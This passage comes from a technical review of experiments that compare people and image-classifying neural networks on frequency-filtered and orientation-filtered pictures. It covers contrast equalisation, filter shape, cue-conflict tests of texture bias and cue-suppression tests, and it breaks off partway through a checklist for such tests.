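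However, unfamiliarity doesn't always cause failure. Krishnamachari and colleagues also tested their two CIFAR-10 networks with a cutoff of 11. The normally trained network's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 78.1%, close to Jo and Bengio's result. The accuracy of the network trained to respond mainly to low frequencies fell only from 87.1% to 86.2%, although its training set contained no filtered images either. This is good evidence that reliance on the missing frequencies caused much of the first network's failure. It doesn't show that the second network had learned the categories better, because its training had made it ignore most of what the mask removes, and it was less accurate on ordinary photographs.

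One control would be a second filter that is just as unfamiliar and changes the pixels by the same amount, but in a band the network is thought not to use. If novelty alone were responsible, both filters should do similar damage. Jo and Bengio's two masks come close to this design, and the ordinary network lost 18 points with the radial mask but only 6 with the random one. However, under the 1/f rule the radial mask removes about 15% of the contrast energy, while the random mask changes only about 5%, depending on which strong gratings it hits, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

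As another kind of control, Yoshihara and colleagues trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on sharp and blurred 224-pixel photographs from 16 categories (chance accuracy 6.25%), but withheld the blurred images of some categories. If training on blurred images helps a network handle blur in general, it should also recognise blurred images of those categories. They also did the reverse, withholding the sharp images of some categories.

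| Withheld during training | Accuracy on withheld images | Accuracy on the same image type, other categories |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred images of 1 category | 19% | 78% |
| Blurred images of 8 categories | 5% | 87% |
| Sharp images of 1 category | 15% | 81% |
| Sharp images of 8 categories | 3% | 90% |

The tolerance of blur hardly transferred, which seems to support Jo and Bengio's doubt about combined training. But the control has a flaw. If the network never receives a blurred truck, blur itself becomes evidence that an image is not a truck. Training rewards the network for using this cue, which is itself a frequency shortcut. This would explain why accuracy with eight withheld categories was below chance. The errors are also consistent with this explanation, because with one category withheld, most of them were trucks that the network labelled as cars. Inside the network, the blurred and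 sharp versions of an image from the withheld category still produced activity almost as similar as for the other categories. The network may have processed the blurred trucks fairly well and then given them the nearest label that it had learned to associate with blur.

To remove this cue, an experimenter could train a network on sharp and blurred images of one set of categories, freeze all but its last layer, and train a new last layer on sharp images of different categories. Blur would carry no information about the new labels, because none of their training images would be blurred. If the network recognised blurred images of the new categories, it would have learned a general tolerance of blur. Comparing it with a network trained only on sharp images would show how much of that tolerance came from training on blurred images.

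Even a general tolerance of blur might not extend to other filters. In Yoshihara and colleagues' experiments, training on both sharp and blurred images of every category brought AlexNet's performance close to people's across a wide range of blur. It helped little with band-pass images that contained only fine detail, which people still recognised much better than the network. Jo and Bengio had predicted this sort of result, suggesting that another filter could open a new gap.

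### Larger images and newer models

Because CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, a radial mask with a cutoff of 11 removes only the range from 11 to 16 cycles per image, about half an octave, apart from the corners of the spectrum. In a 224-pixel photograph, these frequencies have periods of 14 to 20 pixels, which is fairly coarse. A CIFAR-10 network that fails without them might be relying on the outline of a wing or an ear rather than on invisible surface texture.

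Krishnamachari and colleagues applied the radial mask to 224-pixel photographs from 25 ImageNet categories. A cutoff of 37 cycles keeps about 9% of the points in the spectrum, yet the accuracy of a normally trained ResNet50 fell only from 84.6% to 77.2%. With a cutoff of 20, it fell to 54.2%. A version trained to respond mainly to low frequencies scored 83.0% at 37 and 67.8% at 20, so most of the loss at 37 was avoidable. A network trained with random pixel noise did worst, scoring 36.7% at 20. Yin and colleagues had found that such training makes networks less sensitive to high-frequency gratings, but evidently it does not enable them to classify images well without high frequencies.

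Yoshihara and colleagues came closer to Jo and Bengio's full design by training separate networks on sharp images, on blurred images and on both, then testing each at several levels of blur. The network trained on sharp images failed when the blur was strong. The network trained on blurred images did well only near its training level of blur, and a version of it trained on 1,000 categories could barely recognise sharp images. The training blur halves the contrast at about 10 cycles per image, in images with frequencies up to 112 cycles, so it is far more severe than Jo and Bengio's radial mask on CIFAR-10.

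All these networks are small and old by current standards. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, tested a much larger one, an OpenCLIP vision transformer trained on about two billion captioned web images. They blurred the test images with a Gaussian filter that halves the contrast at about 17 cycles per image. Accuracy fell only from 78% to 72%, which was also the average for people viewing the unblurred images. When they shrank the images to 64 pixels and enlarged them again, which also removes fine detail, accuracy was 75%.

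A 6-point loss is much smaller than the ResNet50's 30-point loss at a cutoff of 20, but the tests differ in ways that favour the larger model. It chose among 16 broad categories, and most of its test images were already distorted, for example by added noise, which blurring can partly average away. Its training set is also so large and varied that it probably included many blurry or low-resolution pictures, so the filtered images may have resembled ones it was trained on.

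Wolff and colleagues filtered images only at test time, so their result corresponds to the first row of Jo and Bengio's table. Without results for the other rows, it isn't clear whether the 6 points were lost because the blurred images contain less information or because the model failed to use what was left. Training a new last layer on blurred images, with the rest of the model frozen, would partly answer this and take a small fraction of the compute needed to retrain the whole model.

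## Filters that keep only some orientations

An orientation filter leaves some edges in a photograph almost intact and removes others, whereas blurring weakens every edge regardless of direction. A long straight edge contains many frequencies that all share one orientation, so the edge's energy forms a narrow line through the centre of the spectrum. A wedge-shaped mask keeps nearly all of that line or nearly none, while a ring-shaped mask keeps part of it.

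### Building the wedge

To keep structure around an angle θ₀, an experimenter multiplies each point of the spectrum by a weight that depends only on the point's angle θ. With soft edges, the usual choice is a Gaussian:

$$M(\theta)=e^{-d(\theta,\theta_0)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

Here σ sets the width, and d is the difference between the two angles, which never exceeds 90 degrees because opposite points belong to the same grating. Researchers often quote the full width at half maximum, about 2.35σ, which is the range of angles over which the mask keeps at least half the amplitude. The zero-frequency point has no orientation, so it needs its own weight.

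A hard-edged wedge 30 degrees wide and its mirror image cover 60 of the 360 degrees, or one sixth of the spectrum. RMS contrast is proportional to the square root of energy, so if an image had equal energy in all directions, this filter would reduce its contrast to √(1/6), or about 0.41, of the original. A Gaussian wedge with the same nominal width leaves about 0.35 of the contrast, because it weakens most of what lies inside the wedge.

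The pair of wedges covers exactly one sixth of a round spectrum. The spectrum of a square image has corners, which lie on the diagonals, so the same pair covers 13% of the points when centred on an axis and 21% when centred on a diagonal. Adding a ring-shaped mask that cuts off the corners removes this difference.

A wedge that keeps vertical structure reduces a car's wheel to its left and right sides. A narrow wedge also stretches small details along the orientation it keeps, so leaves turn into streaks, similar to the stripes in some images that HFSS produced.

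The right filter width depends on the purpose. Watson, Hymers and colleagues (2016), in *Patterns of neural response in scene-selective regions of the human brain*, used Gaussian wedges 75 degrees wide so that scenes stayed recognisable. If an image had equal energy in all directions, such a wedge would leave 0.56 of its contrast. Henderson and Serences (2021), in *Biased orientation representations can be explained by experience with nonuniform training set*, wanted images with one precise orientation and used a width of 11.5 degrees, which would leave only 0.22. *A face detection bias for horizontal orientations develops in middle childhood* used an intermediate width, with a σ of about 14 degrees, kept the original phases, and matched the contrast of the pictures after filtering.

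### The surplus of horizontal and vertical structure

Real photographs have more energy in some directions than others, which let Oliva and Torralba's classifier tell coasts from tall buildings. Photographs tend to have more horizontal and vertical structure than diagonal structure, partly because photographers usually hold the camera straight.

Henderson and Serences measured the surplus of vertical and horizontal structure in about 1.3 million ImageNet training photographs. They first faded each photograph to grey outside a central circle, because the straight borders of a picture are themselves vertical and horizontal edges. They then applied filters at 36 orientations and four spatial frequencies, from about 4 to 45 cycles per image, and found that vertical and horizontal structure was the most common. *Horizontal saccade bias results from combination of saliency anisotropies and egocentric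 biases* describes a similar precaution, which was to apply a window that fades towards the borders before measuring the spectrum with 180 overlapping wedges.

Because of the surplus, two wedges of equal width can leave different amounts of contrast. If a horizontal wedge held 25% of a scene's energy and a diagonal one 10%, the filtered images would have 0.50 and 0.32 of the original contrast. Unless the experimenter matches the contrast of the two images, a network might do worse on the diagonal version only because it is fainter.

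### Filtered scenes and the brain's scene areas

Bonner and Epstein (2018), in *Computational mechanisms underlying cortical responses to the affordance properties of visual scenes*, asked which parts of an image a network needs to predict activity in the occipital place area. This region at the back of the brain responds more strongly to scenes than to objects or faces, and its activity reflects where a person could walk. Sixteen people looked at 50 photographs of indoor scenes in a brain scanner. The network resembled AlexNet and had learned to classify scenes by category.

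For each of the 1,225 pairs of photographs, Bonner and Epstein computed how different the brain's patterns of activity were in response to the two photographs, and did the same for the network. The two sets of differences correlated at about 0.30 in several of the network's layers, which is as high as the noise in the brain data allows.

They then gave the network filtered versions of the photographs and calculated how much of its original predictive power survived:

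$$SV=100\times\frac{R_o^2+R_f^2-R_{of}^2}{R_o^2}$$

R² is the share of variation in the brain data that a model explains, using the original images (o), the filtered images (f) or both together (of). For example, if the originals explain 9%, the filtered images 6% and both together 10%, then SV is (9 + 6 − 10)/9 = 5/9, or 56%.

Over half of the explained variation remained when the images contained only high frequencies or only cardinal (horizontal and vertical) edges. Much less remained when they contained only low frequencies or only oblique (diagonal) edges. Both differences were statistically reliable, and they were larger when Bonner and Epstein replaced the brain data with a map of the paths people said they would take through each room.

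The comparison of frequencies is uneven, though. For pictures of about 227 pixels, the low-pass filter halves the amplitude at only about 2 cycles per image and the high-pass filter at about 27. The low-pass images were little more than a few soft blobs, and neither version kept much of the range in between. The result does not show that the network ignores coarse structure in general. The model that Wolff and colleagues tested lost little accuracy under a much milder blur.

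Bonner and Epstein made the orientation versions differently. They ran 3-by-3-pixel filters over each image to detect lines at two orientations, then squared and combined the results. The resulting map shows fine edges but not which side of each edge is brighter. Filters this small are only loosely selective for orientation, so some diagonal structure probably remained in the cardinal images and vice versa, which would tend to shrink the difference between the two versions. On the other hand, rooms contain more cardinal edges than diagonal ones, and the published method includes no step to equalise their contrast.

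The network received the filtered pictures, but the people in the scanner saw the originals, so we can't tell from this experiment whether their brains depend on the same orientations.

In their first experiment, Watson and colleagues showed 25 people indoor and natural scenes through either a horizontal or a vertical filter. They then tested how well a shared category and a shared filter each predicted similarity between patterns of activity in the brain's scene areas. On a standardised scale, category had a weight of 0.82 and filter only 0.17. An indoor scene with only its horizontal structure produced much the same pattern as one with only its vertical structure.

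In a second experiment, with 24 people, low-pass and high-pass filters changed the patterns much more. However, the orientation filters in the first experiment overlapped. Each 75-degree wedge lets through about 37% of the amplitude on the diagonals, so the horizontal and vertical versions shared some structure. The frequency filters, with cutoffs of 2 and 6 cycles per degree, left a gap between the two versions. The larger change therefore doesn't establish that the scene areas are more sensitive to frequency than to orientation.

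### Faces and horizontal structure

Faces provide the clearest human tuning curves for orientation. People identify an upright face best from its horizontal structure. As the filter turns towards vertical, their performance falls along a bell-shaped curve with a standard deviation of about 25 degrees. The eyes, eyebrows and mouth form horizontal bands, and their vertical spacing helps to distinguish one person from another. The outline of the face contributes mainly oblique and vertical structure, so hiding it makes the curve narrower.

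The curve depends on the viewer as well as the picture. Rotating a photograph by 180 degrees doesn't change its amplitude spectrum, because it only swaps each point in the spectrum with the opposite point, which has the same amplitude. But turning faces upside down makes people worse at identifying them at every filter orientation, with a larger drop at horizontal than at vertical, and makes the curve about twice as wide. The amount of horizontal energy therefore can't fully explain why people do so well with horizontally filtered upright faces.

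Li and Cottrell (2012), in *A New Angle on the EMPATH Model*, compared a small network with people on a related task, recognising facial expressions. The human data came from an experiment by Yu, Chai and Chung, in which 15 people labelled faces as angry, fearful, happy or sad. The faces had passed through a 23-degree filter at one of six orientations. EMPATH is a simple model in three stages:

1. Filters at five scales and eight orientations, placed on a 29 by 35 grid, turn a face into 40,600 numbers.
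2. A statistical summary reduces these to 50.
3. A single trained layer converts the 50 numbers into a probability for each of six expressions, from which Li and Cottrell took the highest among the four in the human experiment.

The network was trained on unfiltered faces of 28 people and tested on filtered faces of another person, all with the same RMS contrast. Like the human participants, it recognized expressions best when the filter kept structure near horizontal and worst when it kept structure near vertical. Fear was an exception for both people and the network, because recognition of it fell less when only vertical structure remained. This was partly because both tended to answer "fearful" for those images. Fear made up nearly 40% of the network's answers at that orientation, compared with about 25% near horizontal.

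Averaged over the six filters, the network and people had very similar patterns of right and wrong answers. The rank correlation between their tables of answers was 0.976, or 0.942 for errors alone. However, these averages don't show the effect of orientation. Li and Cottrell had to compare the tuning curves by eye, because the human results came from a poster that gave few numbers. The network's curves were less symmetrical than people's.

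The network also had some indirect exposure to filtered faces, because Li and Cottrell decided when to stop training by checking its performance on filtered pictures of one further person. This probably helped it a little, although training never adjusted its weights to fit those pictures directly.

EMPATH used the same filters as earlier work, and nobody had tuned them to favour horizontal structure. Its horizontal advantage therefore suggests that much of the information about expression is in the horizontal structure of the face. A similar advantage in people need not come from a bias in the visual system, at least for this task. Testing EMPATH on upside-down faces would have been a useful next step, because the image alone doesn't explain how people identify upside-down faces.

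### Training on rotated photographs

People judge small tilts more precisely near vertical and horizontal than near the diagonals, which vision scientists call the oblique effect. Henderson and Serences (2019), in *Orientation representations in convolutional neural networks are more discriminable around the cardinal*, found a similar effect in two ImageNet networks, NASNet and Inception-V3. In the middle and late layers, activity differed most between gratings one degree apart when they were near vertical or horizontal. The cause could have been the training photographs, or the networks' square pixels and square filters.

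In 2021, Henderson and Serences distinguished between these explanations by training 12 VGG-16 networks from scratch, four on upright ImageNet photographs, four on photographs rotated by 22.5 degrees and four on photographs rotated by 45 degrees. They faded out each photograph around a circle so that its upright borders wouldn't add horizontal and vertical edges to the rotated sets. They also left out the usual random mirror flips, which would have turned a 22.5-degree tilt to the left into one to the right.

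The test images were photographs filtered to a single orientation, with random phases, so they contained no recognisable objects. There were 48 images for each of 180 orientations. For every unit i in a layer, Henderson and Serences calculated the Fisher information, a measure of how well its response distinguishes small changes in orientation θ:

$$FI_i(\theta)=\frac{\left(f_i'(\theta)\right)^2}{v_i(\theta)}$$

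The numerator is the squared slope of the unit's average response, and the denominator is how much the response varies between images with the same orientation. A unit is informative where its response changes steeply and reliably. Summing this ratio over all the units gives the layer's total information.

In the middle and deep layers, the peaks in precision depended on the orientation of the training photographs. Networks trained on upright pictures were most precise near vertical and horizontal, and those trained on pictures rotated by 45 degrees were most precise near the diagonals. The shifted biases were about as strong as the upright one. If the pixel grid were responsible, all 12 networks should have favoured vertical and horizontal.

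The grid may still contribute a little, since untrained networks had a weak cardinal bias in their last layers. In the deepest layer, this bias was less than a fifth as large as in a fully trained VGG-16. The trained networks already had a strong bias after 50,000 of the 400,000 training steps.

The networks match human vision only approximately. Their precision dipped at the most common orientations and peaked about 5 degrees to either side, whereas people generally have a single peak. Henderson and Serences attribute the dip to units centred exactly on those orientations, whose responses change little with a small tilt because their tuning curves are flat at the top.

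This is strong evidence that the training set determines which orientations a network represents most precisely, but weaker evidence about shortcuts, because a layer can carry precise information about vertical edges without the network's answers depending on it. A deletion test on recognisable scenes would show whether the answers depend on that information.

### Comparing people and networks on the same scenes

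Experiments that ask people and networks to classify the same orientation-filtered scenes seem to be very rare, if any exist. De Cesarei, Cavicchi and colleagues (2021), in *Do Humans and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Use Visual Information Similarly*, ran a similar experiment with pictures of animals and vehicles, but they changed the pictures' frequencies and phases, not their orientations. The conference abstract *orientation bias and abstraction in working memory* (2025) compares vision models with people's reports of orientations they had held in memory. Unlike people, the models had no orientation bias for natural objects across the full 360 degrees. However, that task concerns which way an object points, not what kind of scene it belongs to.

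A direct test would measure the accuracy of people and networks on the same scenes, at the same contrast, with perhaps twelve filter orientations. A network might score lower than people at every orientation because it was not trained on filtered pictures. That would be a weaker explanation if the network's accuracy peaked at a different orientation from people's, since pictures filtered at different angles should differ from its training pictures by about the same amount. Training a second network on the filtered scenes would help estimate how much information about the category remains at each angle.

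The errors could reveal even more about whether a network relies on the orientation of the energy in an image's spectrum. A filter that keeps only horizontal structure leaves a street with its energy along the vertical axis of the spectrum, as in a coast. A network that relied on this cue would label many such streets "coast", and it would label many of them "tall building" after a filter that keeps only vertical structure. People who could still make out the road and the houses would call both versions a street.

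## What a fair comparison between people and networks must control

A comparison can be unfair even when people and networks are given the same filtered scenes. The filter may leave an image too faint for a person to see, the network may have more possible answers than the person, or the experimenter may select images that favor one of them. Such choices have reversed some published results.

### Contrast

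A high-pass version of a scene is usually much fainter than a low-pass version. Suppose amplitude falls as f to the power −1.2, slightly more steeply than the 1/f rule. The power of each grating then falls as f to the power −2.4, while the number of gratings in a ring grows in proportion to f. The energy between frequencies a and b is therefore

$$E(a,b)\propto\int_a^b f^{-2.4}\,f\,df=\frac{a^{-0.4}-b^{-0.4}}{0.4}$$

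For the band from 1 to 8 cycles per image, the numerator is 1 − 0.4353 = 0.5647. For the band from 28 to 112, it is 0.2637 − 0.1515 = 0.1122. The coarse band therefore has about five times the energy of the fine band and, because RMS contrast scales with the square root of energy, about 2.2 times the RMS contrast. Under an exact 1/f rule, it would have only 1.5 times the energy and 1.2 times the contrast, so the imbalance depends heavily on the spectral slope of the particular photographs.

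*Effects of Spatial Frequency Filtering Choices on the Perception of Filtered Images* (Perfetto, Wilder and Walther, 2020) measured how much the choice of filter matters. In the experiment, 21 people saw greyscale scenes from six categories, such as beaches, highways and offices. Each scene appeared for 53 milliseconds before a noise pattern replaced it. The low-pass versions kept frequencies below 1 cycle per degree, and the high-pass versions kept those above 6. People categorised 89.4% of the unfiltered scenes correctly, compared with the 16.7% expected from guessing.

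| Version | Contrast left as filtered | Contrast equalised |
|---|---|---|
| Low-pass | 48.6% | 52.3% |
| High-pass | 17.3% | 53.9% |

In the first column, people appear unable to categorise a scene from fine detail at all, but in the second they do as well with fine detail as with coarse structure. Brain scan results can change in the same way. Perfetto and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Kauffmann and colleagues in which a scene area of the brain responded more strongly to low-pass scenes until the researchers equalised the contrast, after which it responded more strongly to high-pass scenes.

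To equalise the versions, Perfetto and colleagues subtracted each image's mean and divided by its standard deviation. They clipped values more than two standard deviations from the mean, about 4% of the pixels, and divided by the standard deviation again. Finally, they scaled all versions of a scene together to fit the range of the display.

A network can use contrast too faint for people to see, so leaving the contrast unequal can make people look worse at using fine detail than they are. But equalising it makes the fine detail stronger than in any ordinary training photograph, which can put the network at a disadvantage. Testing people and networks at several contrasts would show whether a difference between them depends on this choice.

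### The edge of the filter

In a second experiment, Perfetto and colleagues kept the same two cutoffs, equalised the contrast and changed only how sharply the filters cut off. They compared a sharp cutoff, a Gaussian filter and two versions of the Butterworth filter, which multiplies each frequency by

$$M(f)=\frac{1}{1+(f/f_c)^{2n}}$$

This is the low-pass form, and the high-pass form is one minus it. The filter halves the amplitude at the cutoff f_c, and a higher order n gives a steeper edge.

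The 18 people in the analysis did better on low-pass scenes when the filter had a sharp cutoff, and better on high-pass scenes when it was Gaussian. There was no clear difference with Butterworth filters of order 2 and order 6. The evidence for the sharp-cutoff result is fairly weak (p = 0.03, in one of four comparisons), but the Gaussian result is very strong.

Perfetto and colleagues think the Gaussian high-pass scenes were easier because they still contained some coarse structure. At 3 cycles per degree, an octave below the cutoff, a Gaussian high-pass filter lets through 16% of the amplitude and a second-order Butterworth filter 6%. At 1 cycle per degree, the figures are 1.9% and less than 0.1%. Even 1.9% can matter, because coarse gratings are strong in photographs and equalising the contrast amplifies whatever the filter lets through.

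A Gaussian low-pass filter lets through some of the high frequencies it is meant to remove. One that halves the contrast at 17 cycles per image, like the filter Wolff and colleagues used, still keeps 6% of it at 34. A network might be able to use this remnant even if people cannot see it. Perfetto and colleagues recommend the second-order Butterworth filter as a compromise between leakage and ripples.

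Perfetto and colleagues also recommend changing how high-pass images are displayed. These images normally show light and dark lines on a grey background, which look unfamiliar. Taking the negative absolute value of every pixel turns both kinds of line into dark marks on a bright background, and this raised accuracy from 49.3% to 57.4%. However, it also makes an area of fine stripes darker on average than its surroundings, so the picture regains some coarse structure. They acknowledge that the step can create new low frequencies, but correctly argue that these come only from the high-frequency content. Even so, a viewer who uses the new coarse pattern is no longer relying only on high frequencies, so the display is unsuitable for testing which frequencies people or networks use.

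### Performance and competence

In the first column of the contrast table, people failed at a task they could do under better conditions. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) describes such cases using the distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows or can do in principle, and performance, which is how it behaves in a particular test. For example, babies seem to expect objects to fall, since they stare longer at one that appears to float without support. They still drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, so they may appear not to know that objects fall.

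A network may misclassify a filtered image of a street only because the filter leaves ripples in the image. Firestone recommends giving machines human limitations, giving people machine limitations, or adapting the task to each. If a difference in performance then disappears, it was probably superficial.

High performance can also mislead. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, trained a ResNet-50 to tell whether an image contained a closed outline among other line segments, a task that seems to require following the line all the way round. The network scored 99.95%, while people picked the image with the closed outline from a pair 88.4% of the time. But the network's accuracy fell almost to chance when the researchers changed the thickness or colour of the lines, although people still scored 90.5% with white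 lines instead of black.

Funke and colleagues then trained BagNet-33, a network that can only use patches 33 pixels wide, and it reached nearly 90% accuracy. It could often identify an open outline from the loose end of a short line, since the distracting lines were all longer. The task therefore had a local shortcut, even though it seemed to require global information. However, the ResNet-50 probably did not depend much on the same cue, because it did well on images with short distracting lines, where BagNet-33 failed. Finding a shortcut that works for one network does not show that another network uses it.

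### Viewing time, image size and answers

A network has no equivalent of viewing time. Experimenters usually show people an image briefly and follow it with a noise pattern, which limits the further processing that a simple feedforward network lacks. Human accuracy depends on how long the image is shown, and this differs between experiments. The scene experiment above used 53 milliseconds, and many object experiments use about 200.

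Firestone describes an experiment by Elsayed and colleagues in which both viewing time and eyesight mattered. They put a model of the retina in front of several networks and looked for adversarial changes that would still fool the networks. Unlike most adversarial changes, these were visible, and people who saw an altered cat only briefly tended to call it a dog. Some of the apparent difference between people and networks had therefore come from the eye, which loses detail that a digital image preserves.

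The size of the image on the retina also determines how a cutoff in cycles per degree converts to cycles per image. In the scene experiments by Perfetto and colleagues, the picture was about 39 degrees wide, so a cutoff of 1 cycle per degree equalled about 39 cycles per image. For a picture 3 degrees wide, a size common in comparisons with networks, the same cutoff would equal 3 cycles per image. A network would receive a recognisable scene in the first case and a few soft blobs in the second. A large picture also extends well into people's peripheral vision, which is blurry, while a network has the same resolution everywhere.

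A fair comparison must also give people and networks the same answer choices. Networks confidently give labels such as "crossword puzzle" to some noise patterns that look meaningless to people. A person would normally describe the pattern, for example as stripes, but an ImageNet network must choose one of its labels. Firestone reports that when he and Zhou limited people to labels from the network's list, people agreed with the network more often than chance. This makes the networks' answers less strange, though it does not show that people and networks process the patterns in the same way.

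### Who selected the images

Stimuli chosen to suit people can put a network at a disadvantage, and vice versa. Ullman and colleagues repeatedly cropped or blurred photographs until most people could no longer name the object. The proportion of people who recognised the object fell by 0.71 between the smallest recognisable crop and the next one down. For computer vision systems, the drop on the same crops was 0.14, and Ullman and colleagues concluded that the systems lacked features critical to human recognition.

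Funke and colleagues repeated the search using BagNet-33 to select the crops, and the network's probability for the correct category dropped by 0.99. Like people, the network had a sharp drop, but at different crops. The size of the drop matters less, because one network's probability can fall from nearly 1 to nearly 0, while the proportion of people who answer correctly averages over individuals who fail at slightly different points.

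Frequency filters can favour one side in the same way. Jo and Bengio chose their cutoffs for people, while Wang and colleagues chose the frequencies in their dominant frequency maps for a network. Filters chosen for people are appropriate for testing whether a network can recognise what people recognise. To compare how people and networks respond to frequency in general, an experimenter should fix a range of cutoffs in advance and report both sets of results at every cutoff.

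Previous experience raises a similar problem. Firestone gave judging whether two shapes are the same as an example of a difference between people and networks that was probably fundamental. Kim, Ricci and Serre had found in 2018 that networks did poorly on this task, which is trivial for people, but their networks had at most six layers. Funke and colleagues took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it on 28,000 images for each problem, compared with 1 million in the earlier study. It reached high accuracy on all the same-different problems, so even a difference that remains after every adjustment for fairness can disappear when another network is tested. When trained on only 1,000 images, the ResNet-50 did worse on these problems than on problems about spatial arrangement, but people have also had a lifetime of practice at the task.

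### The cue-conflict test

The best-known claim about how people and networks differ is that networks have a texture bias. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made it in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). They first tried silhouettes and line drawings, which networks recognised much less well than people did, but those images are very different from training photographs. They therefore used style transfer to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. In style transfer, an algorithm adjusts an image until a network's internal activity matches the layout of one picture and the texture statistics of another.

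From 160 object pictures and 48 textures, they made 1,280 conflict images in 16 categories. Ten people saw each image briefly and clicked on one of 16 icons, with no instruction to prefer shape or texture. (The paper gives the viewing time as 300 milliseconds in the main text and 200 in the appendix.) The score uses only answers that match one of the two cues:

$$\text{shape share}=\frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}}+n_{\text{texture}}}$$

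People had a shape share of 95.9%. AlexNet had 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet (SIN), in which each photograph has the texture of a randomly chosen painting. The network's shape share rose to 81%, so the ordinary ResNet-50's low score reflects its training images more than its design. The new network also handled most kinds of image distortion better than the ordinary one, but was worse on blurred images. Geirhos and colleagues suggest this is because the paintings contain a lot of high-frequency detail and the network relied on sharp edges. A preference for shape therefore does not imply a preference for low frequencies.

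*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) objects to several features of the test. The transferred texture can include colours and pieces of outline. It also covers the background, which gives the texture category more of the image. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape. Burgert and colleagues' own experiment used written labels but no conflict images, so it does not show how much the icons raised the 95.9% figure.

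Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, checked whether people can recognise the cues in conflict images. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, people naming the shapes agreed at 0.73, but those naming the textures at only 0.29. Shape share also doesn't measure how many images a network gets right. A network that answers with the shape category for 8% of images and the texture category for 2% has the same shape share, 80%, as one that answers with them for 80% and 20%.

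The set of labels a network can choose from also has a large effect. Kim and colleagues found that convolutional networks choosing from all their labels gave the shape category for 4% of conflict images on average and the texture category for 21%. When only the test's own categories counted, the figures were 20% and 30%. Based on these averages, shape answers rise from 16% to 40% of all shape and texture answers. Kim and colleagues prefer the full set because it shows what the network would normally answer. But the people had only 16 choices, so the restricted set is fairer for comparing networks with people.

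Kim and colleagues also built a new test with separate shape and texture images. An ordinary ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49 on this test, compared with 0.77 on the conflict images. The lower figure does not show that the old one was wrong, because the new test never puts shape and texture in conflict. A network could recognise each cue equally well by itself and still classify by texture when the two disagree. The new test's shape and texture images also come from different categories, which the researchers chose because people and networks could recognise them.

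### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues removed or weakened one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 50 photographs from each of 16 categories and showed them to 20 people for 200 milliseconds each. Nobody saw the same photograph twice. Each photograph appeared either unaltered or in one of these versions:

- To disrupt overall shape, they cut the image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
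- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6-by-6 grid, whose pieces are about 37 pixels wide.
- To weaken texture, they used a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. This smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the image to grey.

The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the unaltered photographs. The second ResNet-50 has the same design as the first but was trained with a more modern method. CLIP is a vision transformer trained on captioned images.

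| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost 72% of its accuracy when local shape in the images was disrupted, but only about 20% when texture was weakened. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. The modern networks were much closer to people, although their training may have included image alterations similar to the shuffling.

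The two losses are hard to compare because the alterations differ in strength. By the researchers' measures, a nearly identical bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture information, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape information. The network might have lost more accuracy if the filter had removed texture as thoroughly as the shuffle removed shape. Shuffling also adds straight borders at regular intervals, which put extra energy along both axes of the spectrum at multiples of 6 cycles per image.

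The comparison with people also does not rule out a texture bias in the network. Weakening texture reduced people's accuracy by about 2% and the basic ResNet-50's by about 20%, though the network was even more sensitive to shuffling. But the network also lost more accuracy than people did under the other alterations, which could mean that it copes poorly with unfamiliar images in general. The choice of photographs further complicates the comparison, because Burgert and colleagues selected most of them on the basis that a ResNet-50 was highly confident about them.

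The number of categories also affects the result. Under the same kind of texture filter, a ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy on all 1,000 ImageNet categories, compared with about 80% on the 16 broad ones. Telling a dog from a truck requires less surface detail than telling similar breeds apart. Local shape still mattered more in 88% of the 1,000 categories. One exception was the zebra, which the network still recognised unusually well after the shuffling, presumably because much of the stripe pattern survives inside each piece.

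### Why preference and reliance can disagree

The cue-conflict test measures which of two conflicting cues determines the network's answer, while the suppression test measures whether the network still answers correctly when one cue is removed. Suppose a network gives a cat photograph 2 points for its shape and 3 for its texture, and the best wrong category gets 1.5. The network still answers "cat" if the experimenter removes the texture (2 to 1.5) or the shape (3 to 1.5), so it relies on neither cue by itself. But in a picture with a cat's shape and an elephant's texture, "elephant" wins by 3 to 2, so the network appears to have a complete texture bias.

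Now suppose the best wrong category gets 2.5 points, perhaps because the categories now include foxes. Removing the texture leaves the cat with 2 points, so the network makes a mistake. It now relies on texture, although its preference in the conflict image has not changed. Reliance depends on the competing categories as well as the network, which may partly explain why weakening texture did more harm with 1,000 categories than with 16.

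The two sets of results are therefore compatible. A basic ResNet-50 can prefer texture when the cues conflict and still recognise most ordinary objects when their texture is weakened. The same distinction applies to frequency tests. Swapping the amplitude spectra of two images puts their cues in conflict, whereas filtering out a band tests whether the network can classify images without it.

### A checklist for frequency and orientation tests

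1. Give all filtered versions the same RMS contrast, and repeat the test at another contrast. Equalising the contrast raised people's accuracy on high-pass scenes from 17.3% to 53.9%.
2. Report the exact shape of the filter and try a second one. Changing from a sharp cutoff to a Gaussian reversed the advantage of low-pass scenes. Wedge-shaped orientation filters can leak in the same way.
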